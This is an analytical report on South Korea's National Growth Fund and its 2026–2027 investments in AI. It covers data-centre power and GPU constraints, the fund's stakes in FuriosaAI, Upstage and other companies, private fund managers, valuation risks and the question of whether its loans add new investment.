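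The government is making it easier to get AI data centres approved outside Seoul. On 20 November the science ministry announced a fast track for large AI data centres, including those that need a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. Developers in special zones for AI data centres will also be able to skip the non-technical part of the power assessment, according to 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026). These rules suit the fund, which has to place 40% of its money outside the Seoul region. They shorten the paperwork, but developers still have to wait for new lines if a site has no spare power nearby.

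이데일리 reported in August that local opposition, disputes with local governments and slow permits had delayed those lines so much that some of the money budgeted for the grid went unspent. More finance from the fund would do little to solve that problem.

Developers who reserve power without building make the shortage worse. In *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’…정밀 수요예측 체계 시급*, 김 (2026) cited applications for 732 new data centres by 2029 that would need 49.4 gigawatts, about half of the country's peak demand. An audit at KEPCO found that 67.7% of the notices it examined did not reflect real demand. Both figures seem to date from about 2023, before the current boom, so the proportion may have changed. But in September 2026 the draft rules under a new law on AI data centres still did not stop developers from holding unused permits. A deposit that developers lose if they fail to build on time would be a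 simple remedy.

### How much power the 2027 money would need

The fund's own plans for 2027 would add little to national electricity demand. The National AI Computing Center costs about 60 billion won per megawatt. If the fund spent all 10 trillion won on similar projects, they would need about 170 MW, or less than 0.2% of the country's peak demand. The actual figure should be lower, because some of the money will buy shares in companies that don't build data centres.

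ZDNet Korea reported in August that planned AI data centres and chip clusters could eventually need additional electricity equal to almost half of what the country generates. Those plans would cost much more than the fund has, and many will take a decade or more. In 2027, projects are more likely to be held up by the lack of a grid connection at their site than by a national shortage of power stations.

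### Chip deliveries and building time

A shortage of GPUs could also delay projects. Nvidia has said it will give priority to supplying 260,000 GPUs to South Korea by 2030, an average of 52,000 a year from 2026. At the 110 million won per GPU in the Hyundai AI Factory deal, half of the 2027 money would buy about 45,000, nearly a year's share. Brookfield's project and the government's own programmes will also need GPUs. Nvidia is not obliged to deliver the same number each year, and it may supply more than 260,000, but the fund cannot assume that every project will get its chips on time.

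The government's direct purchases are much smaller. In June 2026 the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the AI company Elice to obtain and run 10,000 advanced GPUs, including Nvidia's new Vera Rubin model, for about 2 trillion won (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). That is about 200 million won per GPU, nearly twice the cost in the Hyundai deal, though the GPU models differ and the ministry's budget also covers installation and operating support.

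New GPUs take time to put into service even after delivery. The government obtained 480 Nvidia B300 GPUs in 2026 for companies and researchers. It is offering them free from 30 October to 11 December to check that they work properly, and plans to start regular service in 2027, according to *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026).

Buildings take even longer. The fund approved its investment in the National AI Computing Center in April 2026, and the center should open about two and a half years later, even though the county processed its permits within a month. A similar project approved in mid-2027 would open around the end of 2029. Developers can save time by installing processors in existing data centers, as KOACC will do in 2027, but most of these are near Seoul, where extra power is hardest to get.

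## Shares in AI companies, bought directly and through private managers

By the end of November 2026, the fund had approved 13.45 trillion won for shares in companies of all kinds. The KDB and the committees picked the companies for only about a quarter of this. Private managers invest the rest, so the fund's results as a shareholder will depend mostly on their choices.

### How a direct purchase works

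A direct purchase is normally of new shares, so the money goes to the company rather than to an earlier investor. The KDB selects the companies and sets the terms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Expand Direct Investments and Diversify Indirect Investments* (March 2026).

The size of the fund's stake in a company depends on the valuation. Investors first agree on what the company is worth without their money, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, and each investor's stake is the amount it invests divided by that total. Upstage was valued at about 1.3 trillion won before its 2026 deal and was to receive 560 billion won, for a post-money valuation of about 1.86 trillion won. The 100 billion won from the public half of the fund would therefore buy about 5.4% of the company. At a pre-money valuation of 2.6 trillion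 won, the same investment would have bought only about 3.2%.

A stake of this size gives the fund some influence but no control. Under South Korean company law, holders of 3% of a company's shares can call a shareholders' meeting and inspect its accounts, but they cannot block a major decision on their own. Korean venture investors often get extra protection by buying redeemable convertible preferred shares. They can swap these for ordinary shares if the company does well, or make the company buy them back if it has enough profit. The fund's exact terms with its AI companies do not seem to be public.

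The fund gets its money back when it sells the shares, either on the stock market after the company lists or to another company that is acquiring the business. Until then, any profit is only an estimate.

### FuriosaAI

FuriosaAI, founded in 2017, designs chips for running trained AI models, which is called inference. Its second chip, RNGD, went into mass production in January 2026. The committee approved the 800 billion won investment on 28 May. The public half of the fund was to pay 370 billion won, the KDB 30 billion, and private investors the other 400 billion.

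A chip designer has to pay for manufacturing and memory long before its customers pay for the chips. Digital Today reported that FuriosaAI had not yet reached large-scale sales and that the committee wanted to prevent a funding gap while production grew. The money is also meant to fund a next-generation chip that FuriosaAI is developing with the American chip company Broadcom.

FuriosaAI's deal closed at the end of October, three weeks after lawmakers questioned the FSC about the missing private money. *FuriosaAI Series D* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company raised $620 million at a post-money valuation of about $2.9 billion, or 3.8 trillion won. It had sought $500 million, according to Caproasia, and it plans to list its shares.

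| Investors | Amount ($ million) | Part of the round | Stake bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public half of the fund | 280 | 45% | 9.7% |
| Existing shareholders | 125 | 20% | 4.3% |
| International investors | 110 | 18% | 3.8% |
| Others | 105 | 17% | 3.6% |
| Total | 620 | 100% | 21.4% |

The private half of the deal included KDB Capital, even though it belongs to the KDB, and the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea, which had never before invested directly in a start-up. The international investors are better evidence of outside confidence. The largest was Infinitum, an American firm, and the venture arm of the network equipment maker Cisco also took part.

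FuriosaAI's share price roughly tripled in the fifteen months after July 2025, when the company was valued at $735 million. Reports of the deal said the valuation had quadrupled, but the new valuation includes the $620 million that investors had just put in. Without that money, the company was worth about $2.3 billion.

FuriosaAI planned to make 20,000 RNGD chips in 2026 and says it has secured the memory and factory capacity for more than 40,000 in 2027. LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage already run live services on the chip, according to *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD* (Peddie, 2026). At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, 40,000 chips would bring in $400 million, and the valuation would be about seven times that year's sales. That multiple would not be extreme for a fast-growing chip company, but FuriosaAI would have to sell every chip it makes to reach those sales.

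The main uncertainty is whether it can do so. The government has placed very few Korean AI chips with users, so a plan for 40,000 depends on private and foreign customers. FuriosaAI says that RNGD matches the throughput of an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 and serves twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie said the company did not name the AI model, numerical precision or response time behind this comparison, and advised buyers to wait for independent tests. The chip's low power use is a more certain advantage. Each card draws 180 watts and needs only air cooling, so it fits into older data centres that could not house the largest Nvidia systems.

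The public half needs FuriosaAI to do fairly well just to break even, because it has to pay interest on its bonds. At 3% a year, its 370 billion won stake would have to be worth about 430 billion won after five years, which would value the whole company at 4.4 trillion won. If FuriosaAI sells more shares in the meantime and the fund's stake shrinks by a fifth, the company would have to be worth about 5.5 trillion won.

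### Upstage

Upstage sells companies and government agencies AI tools, including its language model Solar and software that turns documents into data an AI model can use. The committee approved the 560 billion won investment on 30 April 2026. The public half was to supply 100 billion won of it and the KDB 30 billion. Digital Today named SK Networks, Sage Partners, Woori Venture Partners and Mirae Asset among the private investors.

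The money is for improving Solar and the business tools. Upstage had also begun examining the accounts of AXZ, which runs the web portal Daum, as it considered buying the company. Daum has thirty years of news, blogs and online discussions in Korean, which would be useful for training a Korean-language model. But buying a web portal is an expensive way to get training data, and Upstage would also have to run it.

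Upstage's valuation rose quickly too. Investors valued it at about 790 billion won in August 2025, when people in the industry expected it to be worth 2 to 3 trillion when it listed on the stock market, according to KMJournal. By May 2026 the company was aiming for up to 5 trillion. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's First Generative AI Unicorn Emerges... Upstage Secures 180 Billion Won Investment* reported that its revenue was growing by more than 130% a year, and that Hyundai Motor and Kia had become shareholders in an earlier part of the same fundraising.

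The public half's profit or loss depends heavily on the listing price.

| Upstage's value when it lists (trillion won) | Value of the public half's 100 billion won stake (billion won) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 269 |
| 3 | 161 |
| 2 | 108 |
| 1 | 54 |

These figures assume that Upstage sells no more shares before the listing and that its value at listing excludes any money raised in the listing. The fund would make almost no profit if Upstage listed at the bottom of the range people expected in 2025.

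Bloomberg's *AI Startup Upstage Hires KB Securities, Mirae for Korea IPO* (2025) reported that Upstage planned to list as early as the second half of 2026 and by the first half of 2027 at the latest. *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* (Jun, 2026) reported that the dispute over Ha Jung-woo's shares raised new questions about the company's valuation in June. On 20 November Upstage had still not listed and was worrying about how to raise money, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'*. The American AI company Anthropic had just completed the largest stock market listing in history, and some feared that investors' money would concentrate in a few such companies.

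Upstage was not confident about its finances less than seven months after the approval of a 560 billion won (about $420 million) investment, which is a bad sign. It may still have been waiting for part of the money. But large language models are also extremely expensive to develop, and 560 billion won is a small sum for competing with American companies. If Upstage needs another large investment before it lists, the fund will have to either invest again or let its stake shrink.

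### The other direct stakes in AI

The fund's first direct investment was in Rebellions, which designs inference chips. The latest AI project in which the fund took a large stake is HMG AI Factory, Hyundai's computing company.

| Company | Approved in 2026 | Money raised from shares (billion won) | From the public half (billion won) | Public half's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | March | 640 | 250 | 39% |
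| Upstage | April | 560 | 100 | 18% |
| FuriosaAI | May | 800 | 370 | 46% |
| HMG AI Factory | November | 440.8 | 216 | 49% |

The Hyundai stake differs from the others because HMG AI Factory is a new company with assured customers in its own group. It is much less likely to fail than a start-up, but also much less likely to multiply in value. The public half owns 49% of it, enough to block major decisions unless the shareholders' agreement provides otherwise.

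Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage together account for 2 trillion won, more than half of the direct purchases approved by the end of November. Their fortunes are linked, because Rebellions and FuriosaAI compete for many of the same customers and Upstage is a customer of FuriosaAI. Owning shares in two rivals makes sense if the aim is to ensure that at least one Korean chip designer succeeds. It does less to spread financial risk, because a general loss of interest in Korean AI chips would hurt both.

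### How private managers invest the fund's money

The fund makes most of its share purchases through venture capital and private equity firms. The state planned to invest 450 billion won from the budget and 1.5 trillion won from the fund's public half through these firms in 2026, and to attract more than 5.5 trillion won of private money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Growth Investment, Shinhan, and Woori Selected as Indirect Investment Managers*. That would be almost three won of private money for each won of public money.

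The three firms in that headline manage the budget money. Together with the KDB, they select the managers of the individual pools and write the investment guidelines. Each selected manager receives a commitment of public money, raises the rest of its pool from banks, pension funds and other investors, and chooses companies within the guidelines. The fund's committee does not vote on these companies. Years later, the manager sells the shares and returns the proceeds to the investors.

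The original 2026 plan allocated 70% of a 5.6 trillion won programme to blind funds and 30% to project funds, which raise money for a particular deal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Management Plan Announced*.

The KDB and Shinhan Asset Management announced the first eleven winners on 27 May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Indirect Investment GPs Finalized* listed the planned sizes.

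| Category | Number of funds | Total size (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | 1,000 |
| AI and semiconductors | 2 | 400 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 1 | 300 |
| Project | 1 | 240 |
| Small | 2 | 200 |
| "Challenge" | 2 | 150 |
| Kosdaq companies | 1 | 150 |
| Total | 11 | 2,440 |

By the end of November, the seventeen blind funds had raised 7.1762 trillion won, 89% more than their 3.8 trillion target. 전 reported that some had already begun to invest.

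#### How much is set aside for AI

Two of the three blind funds that specialise in AI and semiconductors had targets of 200 billion won each. If the third had the same target and all three beat it by the average 89%, they would hold about 1.1 trillion won, or 16% of the total. This is a guess, and the money covers chips as well as AI. The other funds can also buy shares in AI companies, so the amount for AI could be much higher.

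#### Obligations towards smaller companies

The managers must invest part of their money in small and mid-sized companies. Those in the "small" and "challenge" categories must invest 60% in such companies and must also put 40% into strategic industries, according to Herald Business' *Samho Green, Astone, Aju IB, Paratus selected as final managers*. An investment in a small chip company could presumably count towards both requirements.

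These rules make up for a weakness of the direct purchases, which have gone mainly to companies that were already well known. But larger funds will still tend to choose bigger companies, as far as the rules allow. A manager with 75 billion won can reasonably make fifteen investments of 5 billion each, but one with 500 billion would need to make a hundred, and few firms have enough staff to look after that many start-ups. The unexpectedly successful fundraising will have strengthened this tendency.

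In April 2026 the Financial Services Commission said that, when choosing managers, it would move away from judging them on short-term returns and look at how they increase the value of the companies they own. It also planned to consider their networks, past investments and experience of failure. This could help managers who back difficult technology, but it also gives the selectors more room for favouritism, because the quality of a network is harder to check than a rate of return.

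### The fifteen-year technology fund

Ordinary venture funds in South Korea last seven or eight years, which is too short for some technologies. At a public hearing in July 2026, experts said that quantum computing, aerospace and advanced biotechnology often need at least ten years to reach the market, and that investors tend to stop funding them just before a critical stage.

The FSC responded with an 880 billion won fund that will run for fifteen years and make investments during the first seven. The public half of the National Growth Fund supplies 600 billion won and the government budget 80 billion, so public money makes up 77%, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The fund will start with fields such as next-generation semiconductors and new drugs. AI chips could qualify, but the FSC has not reserved any of the money for AI.

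Private investors have good reason to hesitate to commit money for fifteen years. Someone who wants 8% a year needs each won to grow to 3.2 won in that time. The government can accept a lower return because it borrows more cheaply. At 3% a year, it needs each won to grow to 1.6 won.

The FSC is considering penalties for managers who sell earlier than planned. It also wants to exclude redeemable convertible preferred shares, so that a company in the middle of its research does not have to worry about investors demanding their money back. Some of the experts objected, correctly, that this would leave investors with less protection, but a fund meant for long-term investment should probably not hold shares that let it withdraw its money early. The penalties are more questionable. If a company receives an excellent offer in its sixth year, a manager should be free to accept it and reinvest the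 money.

Fifty-five firms applied for the seven places to run these funds, and 41 of them applied for the smaller size, according to Financial News' *Ouch, it's hot..." 55 Companies Throw Their Hats into the Ring* (2026). Managers preferred the smaller size because the funds last fifteen years. Private money is hard to raise when investors can't withdraw it until the 2040s, and a smaller fund needs less of it.

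### Taking over from the older venture programme

On 23 June 2026, the FSC and the ministry for small businesses and start-ups presented a joint plan that made the link between the National Growth Fund and the older Fund of Funds official policy. Private venture firms will pick the most promising technology companies they have helped grow with the Fund of Funds' money, according to 류 (2026), in *모태펀드-국민성장펀드 '투자 이어달리기' 가동…K-빅테크에 대규모 자금 붓는다*.

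The handover addresses a funding gap, because a venture fund with 50 billion won can help a company start but cannot pay for a chip's mass production. Kim Sung-sik, vice chairman of a council that advises the president on the economy, said in March that promising Korean companies were losing ground or moving abroad because they could not get through this stage.

The arrangement also gives the venture firms a reason to recommend companies they want to sell. They know more about these companies than the KDB does, and a large state investment raises the value of the shares they already hold. One remedy would be to require the original investors to put in more money at the same price as the state.

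The National Growth Fund may have made fundraising harder for firms selected by the smaller Fund of Funds. The Fund of Funds' main investment round for 2026 was to help bring 1.8 trillion won into the venture market. Song (2026) reported in *We're Fed Up with the National Growth Fund* that, by the end of July, 60 of the selected firms had missed the three-month deadline for raising their share. Most postponed until September. Investors were more interested in the National Growth Fund and kept the other managers waiting for an answer.

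The weak Kosdaq over the summer could also explain some of the delay, and the postponed funds could still go ahead. But the National Growth Fund relies on early-stage funds to back companies before it does. If those funds lose their investors to it, it will have fewer good companies to choose from a few years later.

### Whether the fund pays too much

An investor with a large annual target can easily overpay. FuriosaAI's share price tripled in fifteen months, and Upstage's pre-money valuation in April 2026 was 65% above its valuation the previous August. The blind funds then raised 3.4 trillion won more than planned. Much of this money will compete for shares in the same few dozen Korean technology companies, which could push up prices even if the companies don't improve.

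The FSC can reply that private investors also paid, and supplied most of the money for Upstage. Prices for AI companies were also rising worldwide, so the fund did not necessarily cause a higher valuation in Seoul.

This is a good reply, but some investors' money is better evidence than others'. Existing shareholders gain on paper when a new round sets a high price, because their old shares rise too. Investors who expect an early listing may care more about what the next buyer will pay than about what the company will earn. The best evidence is money from foreign investors with no earlier stake and no relationship with the Korean government, and they supplied at most 18% of FuriosaAI's round. That is enough to suggest the price was not absurd, but not enough to show whether it would have been 10 or 20% lower if the state had not invested.

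The KDB's position in the FuriosaAI deal is more awkward because it set the terms of a purchase that roughly tripled the value of its own shares, to about 90 billion won. It had bought 30 billion won of the company's shares in the July 2025 round, at a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily. Three companies in the Industrial Bank of Korea's group, which the state also controls, had invested another 21 billion won.

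The conflict was probably harmless in this case. The public half's new investment is four times the current value of the KDB's 2025 stake, so the state as a whole lost more from a high price than the KDB gained. But the losses and gains appear in separate accounts, and the KDB's gain could outweigh the loss in a company where it already owned a lot and the public half bought little. Publishing an independent valuation after each deal would address the conflict cheaply.

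### Getting the money back

The fund benefits from a high valuation only when it can sell its shares at that price. The Korean stock market is the obvious place to sell, but the Kosdaq's fall made it unreliable in 2026, and Upstage's listing has slipped towards 2027.

New rules on dual listings, in which a subsidiary joins the stock market alongside its listed parent, have added to the uncertainty. The government was late in publishing them, and HD Hyundai, LS and SK postponed or reconsidered plans to list subsidiaries, *HD Hyundai, LS, SK hit pause on IPO plans* (Lee, 2026) reported in June. This should not directly affect Upstage or FuriosaAI, since neither is a subsidiary of a listed group. HMG AI Factory is such a subsidiary, because Hyundai affiliates own 51% of it. The fund will probably have to sell its stake in the company back to Hyundai, so the price in the shareholders' agreement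 matters more than stock market conditions.

Selling a start-up to a larger company is the usual alternative to a listing, but such a sale could set the fund's aim of making a profit against its aim of technological independence. The buyers with the most money for AI companies are mostly American. FuriosaAI reportedly turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025, before the fund existed. If a similar buyer offered $6 billion in 2028, the fund could double its money, but South Korea would lose control of a company it had supported to gain technological independence. The government would find it very hard to approve such a sale. The fund would then have only four or five possible buyers, all Korean conglomerates, and would be unlikely to get the best price.

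The FSC has anticipated part of this. One type of fund under the 35 trillion won programme will finance mergers, acquisitions and business restructuring, so that earlier investors can sell and put their money into new companies. This helps private managers exit, but when one state-backed fund buys from another, the public still carries the risk through a different fund, possibly at a higher price.

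### Pressure on managers to invest quickly

A private manager usually earns a yearly fee based on the size of the fund, plus a share of any profit. If the fee were 1.5%, the average blind fund, with 422 billion won, would pay its manager about 6.3 billion won a year, even before selling any shares. In many funds, the fee is later based on how much of the money the manager has invested. Managers also want to show progress before they raise their next fund. These incentives favour buying soon over waiting for a better price.

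The state also puts pressure on managers to invest quickly. The FSC counts a blind fund towards its annual total when the fund closes, and politicians will then ask why the money has not been invested. A manager short of a quota near a deadline will be tempted to buy whatever qualifies.

Managers have reasons to be careful. They typically put in some of their own money, receive a share of profit only if the fund makes one, and find it hard to raise another fund after a bad one. The long-term technology fund's seven-year investment period also removes much of the pressure to invest quickly. For the seventeen blind funds, the simplest safeguard against rushed investment would be for the FSC to say publicly that it accepts slow investment in the first two years, though this would be unusual for a government with a five-year programme.

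### The state as shareholder and regulator

The fund makes the state a part-owner of companies that it also regulates, buys from and judges in competitions. Upstage has to file its share offering with the FSC, which oversees the fund that will profit if the shares sell at a high price. The science ministry decides whether Upstage stays in the sovereign AI model project, and the fund's stake would lose value if Upstage were dropped. Operators of government-backed data centres will choose between chips from Nvidia and chips from two companies in which the fund owns shares.

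Officials deny that one role affects the other. A science ministry official told Digital Today that the fund's investment would earn Upstage no extra points in the model project, because finance and technology are separate questions. An employee of another AI developer accepted that the scoring was fair but said that more capital was bound to make Upstage's models better. Both can be right, since even a fair contest will tend to favour the company that has received more state money to train its models.

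Harm to the companies' competitors is therefore a greater risk than outright cheating. A Korean chip start-up that the fund turned down has to compete with two rivals that have hundreds of billions of won in public capital, and it may reasonably wonder whether public buyers will treat it equally. The government can answer that it holds minority stakes, that private investors would notice if officials ran the companies badly, and that the KDB has owned shares in Korean companies for decades. But that history includes long and costly rescues, such as the shipbuilder Daewoo's, in which the bank kept supporting a company partly because it had already put so much money into it.

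The same temptation could arise with Upstage or FuriosaAI. Once the government has presented a company as a national champion, refusing it more money looks like an admission of failure. The FSC could protect itself by publishing the conditions under which it would stop investing, and doing so before the next request arrives. Private venture investors regularly stop funding companies, and they lose most of what they put into many of them. A fund that never lets one of its AI companies fail will probably have worse results than those investors do.

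## What the fund adds to investment in Korean AI

The 10 trillion won planned for 2027 is far less than chip makers spend, about what one large private data-centre project costs, and a very large sum for South Korea's AI start-ups. How much difference it makes will therefore depend on who receives it.

Samsung Electronics spent more than 50 trillion won a year on factories and equipment in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the chip boom has probably pushed its 2026 spending higher. Financial News (2026) reported in August that the government's programme included 800 trillion won of semiconductor investment in Honam alone, though it is unclear how many years this covers or how much of it companies have committed to.

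Private data-centre projects are closer to the fund in size. Brookfield's project for Naver will cost 12.6 trillion won, and Newsway, a business news site, reported in September that SK Telecom had raised more than 3 trillion won from Korean and foreign investors. The fund is very large by the standards of start-up investment. Venture investors put about 12 trillion won into South Korean companies of all kinds in 2024, and in 2026 the fund approved deals worth 2 trillion won for three AI companies.

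American technology companies spend far more than the fund. Alphabet, which owns Google, forecast in February 2026 that its capital spending that year would be $175 billion to $185 billion. The fund's $7.55 billion for 2027 is about 4% of that. The fund cannot bring South Korea level with the largest American companies, so it has to be judged on narrower aims, such as whether the country ends up with a competitive AI chip or a good Korean-language model.

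### Other public money for AI

The 2027 budget also contains a lot of money for AI. Most of the amounts below come from the government's September budget proposal of 820.9 trillion won, which the National Assembly later changed, so the final amounts may differ somewhat.

*Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle* (Jun, 2026) reported that the budget's priorities are semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. The government calls these broad spending programmes its "three megaprojects", but the National Growth Fund also supports individual industrial projects under that name. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) put the total for the three programmes and AI at 21.3 trillion won, including a new 2.6 trillion won account for semiconductors.

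The science ministry requested 9.4 trillion won for AI, 84.3% more than in 2026. Money Today (2026) reported that this was 57% of the government's whole AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. Half of the ministry's request, 4.7 trillion won, is for developing a Korean AI model to match the world's best, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The ministry planned to set up a separate fund for the project but had not settled the details.

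The model project may involve as much public money as the 10 trillion won plan, though it has received less attention. If the public half of the National Growth Fund contributes at the same rates as in 2026, it would supply about 4.6 to 5.5 trillion won of the 10 trillion. The state expects to recover most of that through loan repayments and share sales. It will not recover what it spends on researchers and data for the model, though it may own some of the processors.

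#### The Korea Investment Corporation fund

The government also plans a 20 trillion won fund at the Korea Investment Corporation, which manages part of the country's foreign reserves. The fund would buy shares in strategic Korean companies, vote them and hold them with no fixed end date. The government asked the Assembly to change the law governing the corporation by the end of 2026 so the fund could start in 2027.

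Very little of the sovereign wealth fund's 20 trillion won is cash. Lee (2026), in *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*, reported that about 16 trillion would be shares the state already owns in the KDB and other public financial institutions. Another 4 trillion would be shares taxpayers handed over in place of inheritance and gift taxes. The 2027 budget proposal added 500 billion won in cash, according to 이 (2026), in *재경부 내년 예산 39.7조 편성...한국판 국부펀드에 5000억 출자*.

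Moving KDB shares from one public body to another does not in itself increase investment in AI. To invest more than its cash, the new fund would have to sell shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends. If its 20 trillion won of shares paid dividends of 3% a year, for example, it would have 600 billion won a year to invest. The new fund's value would also depend partly on the National Growth Fund, because large losses in that fund could reduce the KDB's value.

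#### The Future Fund

The Future Fund is much larger. It will start with 201.5 trillion won, including 158.5 trillion of "windfall revenue" and 39.2 trillion of tax receipts above the official forecast, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The budget ministry defines "windfall revenue" as tax receipts above their long-term trend, here because of the chip boom.

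Most of this money will not be spent in 2027. According to 임 (2026), *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, 129.2 trillion won will stay in reserve and 39 trillion will pay for projects. Of the project money, 13.7 trillion is for "growth engines" and the rest is for young people, the regions and education. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026) listed nuclear fusion, small reactors and quantum technology alongside AI among the fields the fund will support, so AI will get only part of the 13.7 trillion.

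| Programme | Trillion won | Kind of money | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund, AI target for 2027 | Over 10 | Loans and share purchases, about half of it private | Its first-loss money comes from the budget |
| Three budget megaprojects and AI | 21.3 | Mostly spending | Probably includes most of the science ministry's AI budget |
| Science ministry's AI budget | 9.4 | Mostly spending | Includes the 4.7 trillion won model project |
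| Future Fund, growth engines | 13.7 | Mostly spending | May pay for parts of the two rows above |
| Korea Investment Corporation fund | 20 | Share purchases | Mostly existing shares, with 0.5 trillion in cash |

A rough figure for AI in 2027 is 21 to 22 trillion won, made up of the government's AI budget of about 16.5 trillion and 5 trillion from the public half of the National Growth Fund. Private investors in the fund would add about 5 trillion more. The rows in the table add up to about 75 trillion won, but that total is badly wrong because the Future Fund is a source of money and the megaprojects are a use of it, so the same won can appear in both rows.

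The budget also provides 1 trillion won of first-loss money for the National Growth Fund as a whole. The Assembly kept the amount the FSC had asked for, according to *금융위 내년 예산 9.6조 확정⋯청년미래적금 소득요건 폐지* (도, 2026).

### How much of the fund's money is new

Some of the fund's money replaces older programmes. The Asia Business Daily reported that the FSC planned to merge existing policy funds, including the Innovation Growth Fund and a fund for chip suppliers, into the National Growth Fund. The KDB's earlier loans for chip makers were to average 5.7 trillion won a year, while the new fund planned 10 trillion won of low-interest loans for 2026. If the government would otherwise have kept the old programme going, the increase in low-interest lending was only 4.3 trillion won.

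The private half of the fund may not all be new investment either. South Korea's large financial groups have separately pledged 530 trillion won of "productive finance", according to *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund*. A bank that joins one of the fund's loans could count the same money towards its own pledge. It might also have lent to the company anyway.

Economists use the word "additionality" for investment that would not have happened without a programme. In principle it is a simple subtraction:

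additional investment = investment with the fund − investment without the fund

Suppose a company plans a data centre that costs 800 billion won, and banks are willing to lend whatever it needs. The fund lends it 400 billion at a lower rate. If the company builds exactly what it had planned, the fund adds nothing to investment. If it spends its interest savings on another 20 billion won of servers, the fund adds 20 billion, or 5% of the loan. But if the banks had refused to lend and the company would have dropped the project without the fund's loan, the fund adds all 800 billion, twice what it lent.

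The loan could also bring the data centre forward by two years, which is worth something, but much less than adding a data centre that nobody would otherwise have built. If a project backed by the fund takes scarce processors or power that another company would have used, the country gains less than the project's size suggests.

### The case for public finance

The best argument for the fund is that it can finance companies whose projects are good for the country but do not suit banks that want collateral or venture funds that must sell their stakes within a few years. The state can borrow cheaply and wait longer for a return.

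Some of the benefits also go to other companies, so a private investor has no reason to pay for them. An engineer who learns to design chips at Rebellions may later start a company. Software written for one Korean chip may make the next one easier to use. South Korea would gain from both, but investors in Rebellions would earn nothing from either.

South Korea's history supports this argument. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Nathan Lane, 2025) compared the industries that the government targeted in its heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979 with other manufacturing industries. The targeted industries expanded more, and their gains lasted after the policy ended. Companies that bought their products also benefited. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko, 2021) followed individual companies from the same period and found that those the state had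 subsidised were still larger than others 30 years after the subsidies stopped.

The FSC has compared the fund to that drive, but conditions have changed a great deal. In the 1970s capital was scarce and the state controlled the banks, so a company that the government did not favour could struggle to finance a factory. Samsung and Hyundai can now borrow worldwide. The 1970s programme also built up production inside South Korea, whereas much of the money for an AI data centre pays for American processors. The historical evidence is therefore more relevant to the fund's investments in Korean chip designers than to its loans for GPU purchases.

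According to the Asia Business Daily, some experts think public investment should go where South Korea is most competitive internationally, whether the companies are large or small. This makes sense if the aim is to pick projects with a good chance of success. But the better a project is, the more likely private investors are to finance it, so an excellent project may not need public money.

### Cheap loans for companies that can already borrow

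Samsung's 2.5 trillion won loan is less than 5% of what the company spends on factories and equipment in a year. It is very unlikely that Samsung would have cancelled a chip factory without it. Even if Naver spent all its interest savings on extra servers, its loan would add at most about 20 billion won of investment, or 5% of the amount lent.

A study of exporters in Pakistan suggests that this is a general problem with subsidised credit. In *Export Incentives, Financial Constraints, and the (Mis)allocation of Credit*, Bilal Zia (2008) looked at what happened when some of them lost access to cheap government-backed loans. Exports by privately owned companies fell significantly, but exports by companies listed on the stock market did not, because those companies could find other finance. Nearly half of the cheap loans had gone to listed companies.

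Pakistan's export loans differed from long-term loans for Korean data centres, so the exact share does not apply to Korea. But Naver, Samsung and Hyundai Motor are all listed and have better access to finance than almost any company in the Pakistani study, so the fund's loans to them probably add very little to investment.

Lending to Naver does limited harm, because Naver will repay the loan and the subsidy is small. The bigger problem may be that the KDB's staff and the fund's committees spend time on companies that do not need their help. Such loans also make the 10 trillion won a misleading measure of what the government has achieved.

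Support for mid-sized and large companies can also lead to sanctions under World Trade Organization rules, according to a columnist in The Asia Business Daily who urged the government to prepare. The risk seems greatest for exporters such as chip makers, whose foreign competitors have a reason to complain.

### Loans that keep weak companies alive

Public credit can also go to companies that are too weak to use it well. Inha Oh, Jeong-Dong Lee and colleagues examined this in *Evaluation of Credit Guarantee Policy Using Propensity Score Matching* (2009) by comparing South Korean companies that received state loan guarantees between 2000 and 2003 with similar companies that did not. Matching reduces the risk of mistaking earlier differences between the companies for effects of the guarantees, but it cannot account for differences missing from the data.

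The guarantees helped companies survive and maintain their size, but did not significantly increase investment, research or productivity growth. Less productive companies were receiving the guarantees. If the National Growth Fund had the same effect, it could approve many loans but produce little new investment.

That outcome is less likely here because the fund lends mostly to large companies for specific projects, while the guarantees helped a broad range of firms in the years after the Asian financial crisis. It is also easier to check that a borrower has built a server hall than to check how it spent a general loan. Kim Sang-bong's warning about refinancing applies mainly to smaller companies. So far, lending to companies too strong to need the money has been a bigger problem for the fund than keeping weak ones alive.

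The balance could change as the fund grows to 40 trillion won a year. The largest groups may not want to borrow much more, and the KDB would then have to find new customers. Some will be good companies that banks have overlooked, which is what the FSC wants, but others will be companies that banks turned down for good reason.

### State money in venture capital

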